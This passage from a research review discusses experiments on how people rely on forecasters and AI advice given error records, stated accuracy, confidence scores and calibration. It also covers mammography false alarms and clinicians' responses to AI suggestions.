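The effect may be weaker when the model's advantage is larger. In the airline studies, people's errors were nearly twice as large as the model's, and the share of people choosing the model fell less than in the student studies. The task, participants and payments also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Dietvorst and colleagues accept that people would stick with an algorithm if its advantage were large enough. They report that they ran the second airline study because some similar studies before the first had produced weaker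 results.

Practice might matter too, but people saw at most 15 predictions and then made one irreversible choice, so these studies can't show whether they would have returned to the model after a longer trial. The model also never improved. Participants rated humans as better than the model at learning from mistakes and improving with practice, and Dietvorst and colleagues suggest that people might be less averse to an algorithm if they believed it could learn. However, Short cites a 2024 finding by Rittenberg and colleagues that people trusted an unreliable system too little even when it became more reliable over time.

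### Errors people live through and errors they read about

Experiencing a forecaster's errors is different from reading its error rate, because people can misjudge how often the errors occurred. Short asked students at the end how often the systems had erred. Those who had used the 70% systems gave an average of 32%, close to the true 30%. Those who had used the 90% systems gave 16% in the first experiment and 18% in the second, though the true rate was 10%. A written record would have corrected this and made the 90% systems look better. People may remember rare errors as more common than they were because each one spoiled a decision, but students using the 90% systems saw only two errors in 20 predictions, so forgetting or miscounting one would also have changed their answers considerably.

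People who learn about a forecaster by using it also see its errors in a particular order, and they can't easily tell whether it is generally bad or only had a bad week. In their first month of better forecasts, LeClerc's participants who had started with the large errors made worse decisions than those who had started with the better forecasts. A record of both periods that listed the errors by date would have shown them the improvement.

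People cannot tell which particular forecast to doubt from experience or an average alone. In the road-salting task, the statement that it freezes on 20 out of 100 "days like this" is more specific, because it summarises outcomes for one kind of forecast. It often improved decisions, including among people who also saw the errors for themselves. This makes it more useful than a general record, but it gives the chance of the event rather than the size of the forecaster's past errors.

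None of these experiments gave one group a summary of the same errors that another group experienced, so they can't show which has the larger effect on reliance. (Yin and colleagues varied both the accuracy people were told and the accuracy they observed, with an AI system as the adviser.) In the larger airline study, people who saw both forecasters believed afterwards that the model missed by 6.5 ranks on average, when it had missed by about 4.4 in the predictions they saw. Their estimate of their own average miss, 8.3, was almost exactly right. A one-line summary of the model's and their own actual average errors might have corrected their view of the model. But they already believed it was more accurate than they were, and many still bet on themselves.

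## Experiments that tell people how accurate or confident an AI system is

An AI system that gives advice can also report its accuracy or its confidence. Stated accuracy describes the whole system, as when the makers of a program that detects fake hotel reviews report that it is right 87% of the time. A confidence statement describes a single answer, such as a 60% chance that a particular review is fake. Stated accuracy is an average, so it gives people no reason to doubt one answer more than another, but confidence statements can if the system tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

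People who follow an AI less often may be rejecting good advice along with bad. To show that overreliance fell, researchers have to count rejections of good and bad advice separately, but many experiments report only the total.

### An accuracy figure for the whole system

Lai and Tan (2019), in *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models*, asked online workers to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Half the reviews came from TripAdvisor, and paid writers had invented the other half. Without help, participants were right 51% of the time, no better than guessing, while a simple statistical classifier was right 87% of the time. Each version of the experiment had 80 participants, who judged 20 reviews each and earned a bonus for every correct answer.

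Participants who saw the classifier's verdict on whether each review was fake or real, but no accuracy figure, judged 62% of the reviews correctly. Those who were also told, truthfully, that the classifier was about 87% accurate judged 75% correctly. Participants could not tell fake reviews from real ones by themselves, so they would have done best by always following the classifier, and learning its accuracy brought them closer to doing so.

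Lai and Tan then told other participants, falsely, that the same classifier was 70%, 60% or 50% accurate. Agreement with its verdicts fell only slightly as the stated accuracy fell. Even participants who read that it was about 50% accurate agreed with it more than participants who saw no figure. They also judged significantly more reviews correctly, but only because the classifier was more accurate than they had been told. A classifier that is right half the time on a question with two possible answers is no better than a coin toss, so the 50% figure should have led participants to ignore it, whatever they had assumed about it beforehand.

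Some participants read the same figure with an added explanation that the classifier "is correct 5 out of 10 times". Their agreement with the classifier was about 10% lower than among participants who saw only the percentage, and not significantly different from agreement among those who saw no figure. Adding the frequency therefore largely removed the unwarranted boost. But it did not reduce reliance below the level without a figure, as it should have if people had initially assumed the classifier was somewhat useful.

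Lai and Tan think people find it hard to interpret percentages and act on them. Their results also suggest that almost any detail makes a machine look more credible. Participants agreed with 79% of the classifier's verdicts when the words that had most influenced it were highlighted, about as many as when they were shown its true accuracy. They still agreed with 73% when random words were highlighted, significantly more than when they saw the verdict alone. Showing an accuracy figure may therefore increase agreement partly because it adds detail, however high or low the figure is.

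Participants had little ability to spot the classifier's mistakes. Those who saw the informative highlights judged 72.5% of the reviews correctly. Combined with the 79% agreement rate, this implies that they accepted roughly 79% of the classifier's correct verdicts and 74% of its wrong ones. The gap between the two acceptance rates was statistically significant among participants who read the true accuracy figure but not among those who saw only the verdict, so the figure may have helped a little. A year later, in *Why is 'Chicago' deceptive?*, Lai, Liu and Tan (2020) tried to teach people the classifier's patterns with tutorials. Without further help, the trained participants were only about 60% accurate.

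*How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies can make an accuracy figure easier to understand, but that people who understand it better do not necessarily rely on the system more appropriately or make better decisions with it.

### A long test record and a short recent one

An AI system may be less accurate in use than in its developer's tests, because real cases may differ from the test cases. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) studied what people do when they can compare a model's accuracy in tests with its accuracy in use. In the first experiment, 1,994 people in the United States predicted whether participants in real speed-dating events had wanted to see their dates again. For each of 40 cases, they made a prediction,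 saw a model's prediction and could then change their own.

One group read nothing about the model's accuracy. The others read that it had been right on 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of a large set of test cases. All of these figures were true, because the researchers had built several models, but the models made identical predictions in the 40 cases. After 20 cases, participants saw their own score and the model's, which was always 80%.

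Before they saw this screen, people who had read that the model was 90% or 95% accurate followed it more than the rest. People who had read 60% or 70% followed it about as much as people who had read no figure, and not detectably less. That would make sense if people who see no figure assume that a model is right about two times in three. A cash bonus for correct predictions made no detectable difference.

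After participants saw the screen, stated accuracy still affected how often they switched to the model's answer, but it explained only 1.4% of the variation between participants, down from 6.1%, which means the differences between the groups were about half as large. Unlike the people in Dietvorst and colleagues' experiments, participants never saw which of the model's predictions had been wrong. The 80% on the screen was also a summary figure, so the experiment compares a long record from tests with a short record from cases that participants had just worked on.

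Participants may have given the short record of 16 correct predictions in 20 cases too much weight. The test set contained 500 cases, although participants read only that it was large. If the 20 new cases were of the same kind, a model with 90% accuracy on the test set would still have 89.6% accuracy across all 520 cases. A score of 16 out of 20 is also compatible with a true accuracy anywhere from 56% to 94%. But participants couldn't know whether the test cases resembled theirs, and someone who doubts this has good reason to prefer even a short record on cases like their own.

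Yin and colleagues varied the score people saw in two further experiments. In one, with 757 people, the model got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 cases right. After a perfect score, people who had read that the model was 90% accurate still followed it more than people who had read 60%, but there was no detectable difference after a score of 55%. In the other, 1,042 people read a stated accuracy of either 50% or 90% and then saw a score of 55%, 80% or 100%. Both the stated accuracy and the score affected how often people followed the model afterwards, although its later predictions were the same for everyone.

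In an exploratory analysis, Yin and colleagues also found that people tended to follow the model more if it had outscored them, except when its score was far below its stated accuracy. Publishing a flattering test result might therefore make people rely less on a system, even one that is better than they are. The researchers measured how often people agreed with the model or switched to its answer, and how much people said they trusted it. None of these measures distinguishes good advice from bad, so the experiments show that accuracy figures change reliance but not that they reduce overreliance.

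### Knowing one's own errors

Under the benchmark weight, an adviser's average error is of little use to people who don't know their own average error. Tse, Hanaki and Mao (2024), in *Beware the performance of an algorithm before relying on it*, tested this with 288 students at Osaka University in December 2020. The students looked at a year of prices for an unnamed stock, forecast the price 30 days later, and then saw an algorithm's forecast and could revise their own. All of them read the algorithm's mean absolute error as a percentage of the actual price, which was 4.9% for a good algorithm and 18.4% for a bad one. The students' own forecasts missed by about 8%.

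Some students went straight to the main task. Others first practised on ten stocks and then saw either their own errors or their own errors beside the algorithm's. The table shows the average weight each group put on the algorithm's forecast when students could revise their own forecasts to any number.

| What students knew besides the algorithm's average error | Weight on the good algorithm | Weight on the bad algorithm |
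|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 0.52 | 0.47 |
| Their own errors in practice | 0.44 | 0.17 |
| Their own and the algorithm's errors in practice | 0.48 | 0.17 |

Without practice, students put almost the same weight on both algorithms, although one had nearly four times the average error of the other. Once they knew their own errors, they relied much less on the bad algorithm and only slightly less on the good one, which is the effect an error record should have.

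The benchmark weights, based on the stated errors and the students' own errors in practice, are about 0.74 for the good algorithm and 0.16 for the bad one. Students who had practised therefore seem to have given the bad algorithm almost exactly the benchmark weight, but it still made their forecasts significantly worse. A likely reason is that the benchmark assumes independent errors, but an unexpected jump in a stock's price makes every forecast miss in the same direction. If the correlation between a student's errors and the bad algorithm's is above about 0.44, the best weight on the algorithm is zero.

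In another part of the experiment, students had to choose between their own forecast and the algorithm's. They chose the bad algorithm's forecast 48% of the time without practice and 20% of the time after seeing their own errors. Using the bad algorithm's forecasts raised the average error from 8.2% to 10.3% among students without practice, and from 6.6% to 7.8% among those who had seen their own errors. Even the second group would have done better if they had never seen the algorithm's forecasts.

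Practice also made students choose the good algorithm less often, 48% of the time instead of 62%, although they had just learned that it was more accurate than they were. Tse and colleagues call this algorithm aversion. Alternatively, students may have expected to miss by much more than 8% until practice showed them they were more accurate than that. Choosing the algorithm less often did not make their forecasts significantly worse. Since every student read an average error, the experiment can't show whether publishing one is better than publishing none.

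Other research suggests that reliance on AI also depends on how people view their own ability. According to *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026), He, Kuiper and Gadiraju found in a study of 249 people that those who overestimated their own competence tended to rely too little on AI advice. Ma and colleagues found that people with better-calibrated self-confidence relied on AI more rationally.

More information about a system's performance can also lower reliance that was already too low. In *Effect of Shared Information on Trust and Reliance* (2006), Gao and Lee had 24 engineering students forecast demand for a product over 75 rounds. In each round, the students made a forecast, chose one of two statistical models, saw its forecast and revised their own. At the end of each round, half of them also saw the forecast from the model a simulated second user had chosen, so they could often see how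 the model they hadn't chosen had done.

The extra information made students adjust their forecasts less towards the model they had chosen, mostly early on and when demand was changing sharply. Students chose the better model about 65% of the time with or without it. In interviews, they said the bad misses had made them realise how wrong the models could be, even though they had also seen good forecasts. Final forecasts were about 86% accurate in both groups, but would have been 95% accurate if students had always adopted the better model's forecast. With only 24 participants, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference in accuracy. Gao and Lee concluded that sharing such information may help people who trust a system too much, but not people who trust it too little.

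### Confidence in a single answer

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, repeated the speed-dating task with a confidence score beside each of the model's predictions. They varied the model's level of confidence, its stated accuracy and its accuracy in the first 20 cases. Participants thought that a more confident model was more likely to be right, but its confidence had no reliable effect on whether they followed it. Stated accuracy and accuracy in the first 20 cases affected both how likely participants thought the model was to be right and whether they followed it. Each participant worked with either a generally confident model or a generally unconfident one, so this comparison doesn't test whether people follow a model's confident predictions more than its less confident ones.

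In *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*, Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) tested ways of showing an AI system's confidence to 50 people with no training in diagnosing skin cancer. Participants judged whether 15 photographs showed cancer, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The AI was right in 12 cases. One group saw no confidence figure, and a second saw the AI's raw confidence as a percentage. A third saw a percentage the researchers had adjusted to match the AI's accuracy on similar cases. A fourth saw the adjusted figure as a frequency, for example that the AI would call 72 of 100 similar cases benign and 51 of those 72 would really be benign.

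Only the group shown frequencies switched to the AI's answer detectably more often when its confidence was higher. On this measure the frequencies improved reliance, as they had in Lai and Tan's experiment. But they did not reduce switching to wrong answers. Participants who had disagreed with a wrong answer switched to it in 44% of cases without a confidence figure, 50% with the raw percentage, 61% with the adjusted percentage and 57% with the frequency. These differences could easily be due to chance, because each group had only 18 to 24 such cases.

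Across all four groups in Cao and colleagues' study, participants switched in 53% of the cases in which they had disagreed with wrong advice. The totals of correct answers before and after the advice imply that they switched in about 52% of the cases in which they had disagreed with correct advice. As a group, they therefore did not distinguish good advice from bad. Their accuracy rose from 53% to 67% because most of the advice was good.

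More recent experiments have studied language models, which can express doubt in words as well as numbers. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (Chen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) cites several studies in which conveying uncertainty reduced people's reliance on a language model.

Some of this research suggests that showing an AI system's uncertainty makes people rely less on its good advice as well as its bad advice. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024) tested ways of improving reliance on a language model, using questions from the American law school admission test and numerical estimates. Displays of uncertainty could make people think the model was less accurate and less useful, which made them more averse to its advice in general. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered questions with a language model's help and rated their confidence in their final answers from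 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.25 without information about the model's uncertainty, 4.09 with an uncertainty score for the whole answer, and 3.96 with scores for the relations between its parts. Uncertainty scores for individual words or word fragments made no significant difference. People were more confident when the model was right, but the displays did not significantly change that difference, so they seem to have made people more cautious about right and wrong answers alike.

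Some of the evidence is positive. In *Engaging with AI* (2025), people who saw an AI system's confidence followed it more when it was right and less when it was wrong, as would be expected if overreliance had really fallen. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people rated their confidence in their own decisions at about 5.9 on a scale from 1 to 7 when the AI was very certain, and between 5.5 and 5.7 when it was not. The difference was statistically significant but small, and confidence in a decision does not show whether someone followed the advice.

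These results are probably mixed partly because showing an AI system's confidence is useful only if that confidence is higher for correct answers. It can then help people choose which answers to rely on. If the system expresses the same doubt about every answer, showing that doubt can only lower reliance on all of them. Readers cannot distinguish these two cases when an experiment reports only average trust or average confidence.

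People may also infer how reliable an answer is from the way a model writes it. Steyvers and colleagues ran experiments with 301 participants on how the style of a language model's explanations affects people's confidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve*, which describes this work, suggests that a detailed and confident explanation can make people trust the AI and also think they understand the subject better. Kim and colleagues, cited by Chen and colleagues, found that people are better at noticing when a language model's answers are inconsistent than when they are wrong. A figure such as "60% confident" may therefore have little effect when it accompanies several fluent paragraphs with no visible contradictions.

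Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that people can become more selective about which AI answers they rely on without seeing an accuracy or confidence figure. They randomly assigned 604 people to watch a short video that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions, or to watch no video. Those who watched the machine video were less likely to rely on logically inconsistent answers. This selectivity would not help them with answers that are wrong but consistent.

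### Confidence beside its own past accuracy

A display could combine confidence and accuracy figures. For example, when an AI gives an answer with 90% confidence, the screen could also show how often its past answers with 90% confidence were right. Readers could use this record of past errors to correct the stated confidence. No published experiment appears to have tested this exact display, but several have tested similar ones.

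How people should respond to the display depends on how accurate they are without the AI. Suppose that someone is right 65% of the time on yes-or-no questions, that the AI's errors are independent of theirs, and that the two disagree. If the answers the AI gives with 90% confidence are right 90% of the time, the AI will be right in 83% of these disagreements. If those answers are right only 70% of the time, it will be right in 56%, so the person should be much less sure but should still follow the AI. They should keep their own answer only if the AI's answers at that confidence are right less than 65% of the time. An accurate record of the AI's overconfidence will therefore often be a reason to feel less certain of its advice, but not to reject it.

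Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, tested a general warning of this kind. In two experiments with 126 people each, participants decided whether photographs showed New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They answered, saw an AI's answer with a confidence percentage, and answered again. The AI's average confidence was 60%, 70% or 80%, but it was right 70% of the time in each case. People were right about 65% of the time on photographs like these without help.

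In the first experiment, participants had to judge for themselves whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, while in the second they read which it was. The text about overconfidence gave the example of an AI that claims 90% confidence but is right 70% of the time. Participants in both experiments answered ten practice questions, but only those in the second learned whether their answers were correct and how accurate the AI had been. Everyone then judged 30 photographs without feedback. In the table, Li and colleagues use "misuse" for accepting wrong advice and "disuse" for rejecting correct advice.

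| AI's average confidence | Misuse without help | Misuse with help | Disuse without help | Disuse with help | Gain in accuracy without help | Gain in accuracy with help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% (underconfident) | 30% | 32% | 83% | 80% | 6.5 points | 7.0 points |
| 70% (well calibrated) | 28% | 29% | 73% | 73% | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| 80% (overconfident) | 41% | 32% | 73% | 80% | 7.2 points | 8.0 points |

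These rates are useful for comparing the groups, but they are not the percentages of correct advice rejected and wrong advice accepted. Participants with the well-calibrated AI adopted 57% of its advice overall. If they had rejected 73% of the correct advice and accepted 28% of the wrong advice, they would have adopted at most 28%.

The warning about overconfidence raised the share of participants who recognised that the AI was overconfident from 26% to 74%. Misuse fell significantly, but disuse rose significantly, so accuracy barely changed. Participants trusted the AI's predictions less, although the predictions were exactly as accurate as before. Under the assumptions above, adapted to three options, the AI would be right in about half of its disagreements with a typical participant, and the participant would be right in about 40%. Rejecting its advice more often was therefore a mistake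 unless participants could tell which of its answers were wrong.

The example in the warning may have contributed to this. It described a 20-point gap between confidence and accuracy, twice the real gap. Anyone who subtracted 20 points from the AI's average confidence of 80% would have concluded that it was slightly less accurate than they were. But participants had also seen how accurate the AI was in the practice questions. People who learned that their AI was underconfident had good reason to follow it more, yet their disuse did not fall significantly. Participants seem to have taken poor calibration in either direction as a sign of a generally poor system.

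This comparison needs some caution because it is between two separate experiments, and because the help combined a written statement about the AI's confidence with feedback on the practice questions. In the first experiment, which allows a cleaner comparison, participants gained 4.7 points more accuracy from the well-calibrated AI than from the overconfident one. Improving the confidence figures thus seems to have helped people far more than warning them that the figures were wrong.

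Cao and colleagues' frequencies look even more like the combined display because they describe results in 100 similar cases. But the researchers calculated them from the AI's adjusted confidence instead of counting how its past answers had turned out. The frequency and the confidence always agreed, so participants could not have used one to discover that the other was too high.

People can learn to correct for errors in an AI's stated confidence if they see enough of its answers and their outcomes. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, then an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots, along with its confidence. Participants judged whether the AI was right and immediately learned whether their judgement was correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so the AI's confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right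 half the time, and each person made 50 judgements.

| AI's confidence | Wrong answers accepted, first ten judgements | Wrong answers accepted, last ten | Correct answers accepted, last ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 48% | 18% | 90% |
| Overconfident | 62% | 19% | 92% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 68% | 35% | 73% |

With the overconfident AI, people learned to reject most of the wrong answers while accepting nearly all of the correct ones, so overreliance fell without the general loss of trust found in Li and colleagues' experiment. The reversed confidence figures were harder to use well, and 44% of the people who saw them did not learn to do so.

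Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a formula. If c is the AI's stated confidence and v is how likely a person thinks it is to be right, then

log(v ÷ (1 − v)) = b + w × log(c ÷ (1 − c))

Here b is the person's general trust in the AI and w is how strongly they respond to its confidence. At the start, b averaged 0.60 and w averaged 0.69, so a typical person believed that an answer with 90% confidence had about a 90% chance of being right, but that an answer with 50% confidence had a 65% chance. People adjusted both values after each outcome, and adjusted them more when the outcome surprised them more. A display of past accuracy at each level of confidence would show people the relationship between c and v without 50 rounds of trial and error.

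But the experiment made this relationship unusually easy to learn. Based on the distributions Li and Steyvers used, the overconfident AI was right only about a quarter of the time when it showed 70% confidence, but about 95% of the time when it showed 80%, so people only needed to find one cutoff. They also had no opinion to defend, since the dots gave them no evidence. Someone using a real system would have to learn from much smaller differences, often without finding out whether the AI's answers were right.

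A written record would avoid the need for feedback but would require many past answers at each level of confidence. If an AI got 14 of its last 20 answers with 90% confidence right, its true accuracy at that level could be anywhere from 46% to 88%. The AI is probably overconfident, but someone who is right 65% of the time still couldn't tell whether to follow it.

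## Evidence from patients and clinicians

Medical tests often have much longer error records than AI systems do, because researchers can compare a test's results with the eventual diagnoses of large numbers of people. But an individual patient can do little with this record. The error rates describe groups, and a woman's own outcome can't show whether the 3% risk of breast cancer that her doctor gave her was right. She also can't learn from dozens of trials, as the students who salted roads could, because she may have only one test a year. A false alarm can lead to an unnecessary biopsy and a missed cancer can delay treatment, so distrusting a test in general is not a cautious choice.

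### False alarms per 1,000 people screened

Sensitivity is the share of people with a disease whom a test flags, and specificity is the share of people without it whom the test clears. To work out the number of false alarms from these rates, a reader also needs the prevalence, the share of people tested who have the disease.

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* reports sensitivity and specificity for mammograms that went to two readers in turn, with the second making the final decision. Sensitivity was 90.7% and specificity 83.6% when a radiologist read first, compared with 85.2% and 79.5% when an AI system did. At a prevalence of 0.6%, 6 of every 1,000 women screened have cancer. With a radiologist reading first, the readers would find 5.4 of those cancers (6 × 0.907) and raise 163 false alarms among the other 994 women (994 × (1 − 0.836)).

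| Per 1,000 women screened | Radiologist reads first | AI reads first |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 5.4 | 5.1 |
| Cancers missed | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| False alarms | 163 | 203 |

Either way, only two or three in every hundred women recalled for more tests would have cancer, even though the test detects about 90% of cancers. Healthy women outnumber women with cancer by 166 to one, so even a modest error rate among them produces most of the recalls.

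A single accuracy figure, like the 87% that Lai and Tan gave their participants, would be nearly useless here. With a radiologist reading first, the readers would classify 84% of women correctly. Someone who declared every woman healthy would classify 99.4% correctly but find no cancers.

The number of false alarms in the table is probably too high for ordinary screening. The study's accuracy figures imply that about a fifth of the women in its sample had cancer, and mammogram readers who see that many cancers may call back more women than usual. Kahn and Luce (2003), in *"False Alarm" Mammography Results*, note that about half of women have at least one false alarm in a decade of annual screening. If false alarms were independent from year to year, that would be about 67 false alarms per 1,000 screens.

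### Patients after a false alarm

Marketing researchers Kahn and Luce tested whether a false alarm makes women less willing to return for screening. They recruited women in a hospital's mammography waiting room who had never been diagnosed with breast cancer. In the main study, 97 women imagined one of three results, which they received in an envelope to make it feel more real. The first was a normal mammogram. The second was a suspicious mammogram that a more accurate test then showed to be a false alarm. In the third, the follow-up test found no cancer but found tissue changes that raised the woman's future risk.

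Women who imagined the false alarm were less inclined to return for regular screening than women in either of the other groups. In the published article, *Understanding High-Stakes Consumer Decisions*, Kahn and Luce describe this as delaying the next mammogram. These women were also less likely to believe that a positive mammogram indicates cancer, and this belief may well have become more accurate, because 80% to 90% of abnormal screening mammograms are false alarms. But frequent false alarms don't mean that a test misses many cancers, so they are a poor reason to trust a normal result less. They justify avoiding screening only if the worry and extra tests outweigh the benefit of finding a cancer early.

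Women in this study also read one of three short texts after the first result. One described mammograms. Another explained that a positive mammogram is not definitive and is only a first step in screening. This explanation is similar to an error record, but it gives no error rate. Compared with the plain description, it reduced stress and increased willingness to return among women who imagined a false alarm. It made no difference to women who imagined the other two results.

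The third text, which was about the value of breast self-examination and gave women something they could do themselves, had the same effect as the text about errors. The benefit may therefore have come from reassurance or a sense of control rather than from a better understanding of the test. The groups were also tiny, with only about eleven women in each of the nine combinations of result and text.

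People's own false alarms seem to affect their view of a test more than its general error rate does. In the first of the three studies, with 64 women, those who imagined a false alarm thought the test gave more false alarms than did those who imagined a normal result. This was true for both mammograms and an invented skin test that predicted wrinkles. Earlier, in the four laboratory experiments of *Avoidance Or Vigilance?*, Luce and Kahn (1999) found that a false positive made people think a test was less accurate even when its error rates stayed the same. One more false alarm should hardly change anyone's view of a rate estimated from thousands of women. The effect resembles the recency bias of people who read central bank forecasts, except that here a single personal experience seems to outweigh a long record of other people's results.

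Studies differ on whether women who have had an actual false positive are less likely to return for screening. Kahn and Luce cite a state registry study in which these women were more likely to return at 18 and 30 months than women with a correct normal result. Kahn and Luce suggest that doctors and nurses may already be giving patients information that offsets the effect found in the waiting room. DeFrank and colleagues, however, cite Canadian studies in which false positives seemed to reduce later screening.

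Medical advice may explain some of the disagreement. DeFrank and colleagues (2012) compared women who reported that their doctors had advised regular screening in the past year with women who reported no such advice. Among women without the advice, 18% of those with a false positive did not keep up with screening, compared with 7% of those with normal results. Among women with the advice, 7% of those with a false positive and 10% of those with normal results did not keep up, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study did not assign the advice at random, and women who skip screening may also be more likely to forget that a doctor recommended it. In both groups, women with a false positive worried more about breast cancer, thought more about the benefits of screening, and believed more strongly that abnormal results do not mean cancer. So women can learn that a test often errs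 and still keep using it.

None of these studies gave patients a table like the one above and then measured their choices. Kahn and Luce's text contained no numbers, and the studies of real false positives recorded what women did after experiencing an error, not after reading about one. The studies do suggest that patients shown such a table might take a high number of false alarms as a reason to avoid screening, unless someone also explains what the test is good for.

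### Telling doctors how often an AI system is wrong

People respond differently to the same AI system when it is described as right 80% of the time than when it is described as wrong 20% of the time. In the first experiment of *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, participants used an AI system's help to classify samples with different proportions of dark and light cells. The AI gave wrong advice on samples that were 40% dark and 60% light. The table shows participants' error rates on those samples and on equally difficult samples for which the advice was right.

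| What participants read about the AI | Errors when its advice was wrong | Errors when its advice was right |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 29% | 5% |
| It is 80% correct | 20% | 6% |
| It is 20% wrong | 13% | 7% |

Participants who read that the AI was 20% wrong accepted less than half as much wrong advice as those who read nothing, and significantly less than those who read that it was 80% correct. The small differences in the last column could be due to chance. A reduction in overreliance should produce this pattern, which appeared in few of the previous section's experiments with lay users.

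A likely reason is that participants could check the advice themselves. Even without reading about the AI's accuracy, they got almost every clear-cut sample right, so they could use their own judgment once something prompted them to. People judging hotel reviews had no such reliable judgment to use. Doctors' ability to check advice is somewhere in between and depends on the case. Comparing dark and light cells takes no medical knowledge, but a doctor who is unsure about a shadow on a scan might react to the same warning by doubting good and bad advice equally.

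Showing past performance does not always help. *Engaging with AI*, which had positive results for confidence figures, also tested a chart of the AI's past performance. With the chart, people became slightly, though not significantly, worse at judging when to follow the AI, and many still followed it when it was wrong.

In *Primary Care Doctors’ Perspectives and Experiences*, an interview study of a program that uses AI to sort chest X-rays, one doctor wanted to know the system's sensitivity, its specificity and the standard it was measured against before trusting it. Another had heard in a briefing that sensitivity was high and felt reassured that an X-ray the AI reported as normal probably was normal. That inference is sound, but it depends heavily on how common disease is among the people being X-rayed. In the mammography example, a woman's chance of having cancer is 0.6% before anyone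 reads the image, so a doctor would already be right to expect no cancer. A normal result from the pair with a radiologist reading first lowers that chance to about 0.07%. The interviews can't show whether the reassured doctor went on to miss more of the AI's mistakes.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product.

  

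The system's first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish its credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. The least experienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. The most experienced rated 82.3% and 45.5% correctly.

The first ten suggestions were all correct, but only 70% of the later ones were. A run of ten correct answers is just about compatible with a true accuracy of 70%. The radiologists had in effect seen a short error record that made the suggestions look more accurate than they later proved to be. The experiment had no group with a worse start, so it can't show how much of the later overreliance came from those ten cases.

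*Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists*, a pilot study on lung cancer, found that radiologists missed 2.7% of cancers without AI and 20.7% to 33.0% when the AI wrongly reported nothing abnormal. The researchers presume that radiologists will follow an AI's mistakes more often if they believe it is more accurate. If so, showing doctors an honest record of high accuracy would lead them to accept more wrong answers, even as it improved their decisions overall.

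Doctors can make the same mistake as an AI without relying on it, because doctors and AI systems find some of the same cases hard. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* compared doctors who saw an AI's suggested diagnosis with doctors who did not. When the suggestion was wrong, doctors who saw it gave the same wrong diagnosis in 29 of 51 consultations (57%), and doctors who did not see it gave that diagnosis in 19 of 47 (40%). The difference could be due to chance. Without the second group, researchers might have attributed all 29 errors to the AI.

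Doctors also reject a lot of good advice. In *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence*, correct suggestions led examiners to fix a wrong diagnosis in about 8% of decisions, but in 16% of cases examiners disregarded a correct suggestion and got the diagnosis wrong. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that AI predictions did not improve radiologists' performance on average, partly because the radiologists gave them too little weight. The radiologists also treated the predictions as independent of their own information, a doubtful assumption that the benchmark weight also depends on.

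In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists who were more inclined to trust technology followed correct advice more often, but wrong advice also led them to abandon correct decisions more often.

Citations had a similar effect in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026). A language model's answers raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When physicians thought a cited source supported the answer, they adopted 77% of the correct advice that contradicted them, compared with 34% when they saw no such support. They also accepted more of the wrong advice, 65% compared with 8%. Physicians thus relied on the advice more, and were worse at telling good advice from bad, when they thought a source supported it. However, they may have been readier to see support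 for answers they already believed.

Doctors don't easily learn an AI's error rate from practice. Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026), in *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, asked physicians to treat fictitious patients whom an AI had classified as highly or barely sensitive to a treatment. All the patients were in fact equally sensitive. The physicians received feedback that could have revealed this, but they still struggled to learn that the classification was wrong.

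General efforts to improve doctors' judgement of AI have had limited success. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, ten physicians did an exercise meant to help them trust the AI only when it was right, and ten did not. Those who did the exercise got 41.5% of diagnoses right, compared with 46% for the others, a difference that could be due to chance. After the exercise, the physicians' trust was well placed in only 61.5% of cases.

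### Labels for clinical models

A hospital could put an AI system's error record on a model card, a label that summarises the system's purpose and its performance in validation tests. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) proposes a series of workshops, each using the output of the last, to work out what transparency should mean to the people affected. It notes that model cards rarely match what patients and informal caregivers regard as enough transparency. The workshops would help decide what information to provide, but they would not show whether a label changes which advice clinicians follow.

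The same paper gives reasons not to assume that a label would help. It cites an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues in which a biased model made clinicians' diagnoses less accurate, and standard explanations of the model's predictions did not prevent this. It also cites a finding by Qazi and colleagues that training in AI literacy did not eliminate overreliance on a language model's diagnostic advice. A label is less demanding than a training course, so it is unlikely to do much better unless it tells clinicians something specific about the case in front of them.

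Labels can also mislead if they copy validation results without adjusting for prevalence. In the mammography study's sample, where about a fifth of women had cancer, nearly 60% of the alarms would have been correct with a radiologist reading first. In a screening program with a prevalence of 0.6%, only about 3% would be correct, so a label with the 60% figure would badly mislead clinicians there. Sensitivity and specificity vary less between settings, but clinicians would have to adjust for local prevalence themselves. It would be more useful to print the expected number of false alarms and missed cases per 1,000 local patients.

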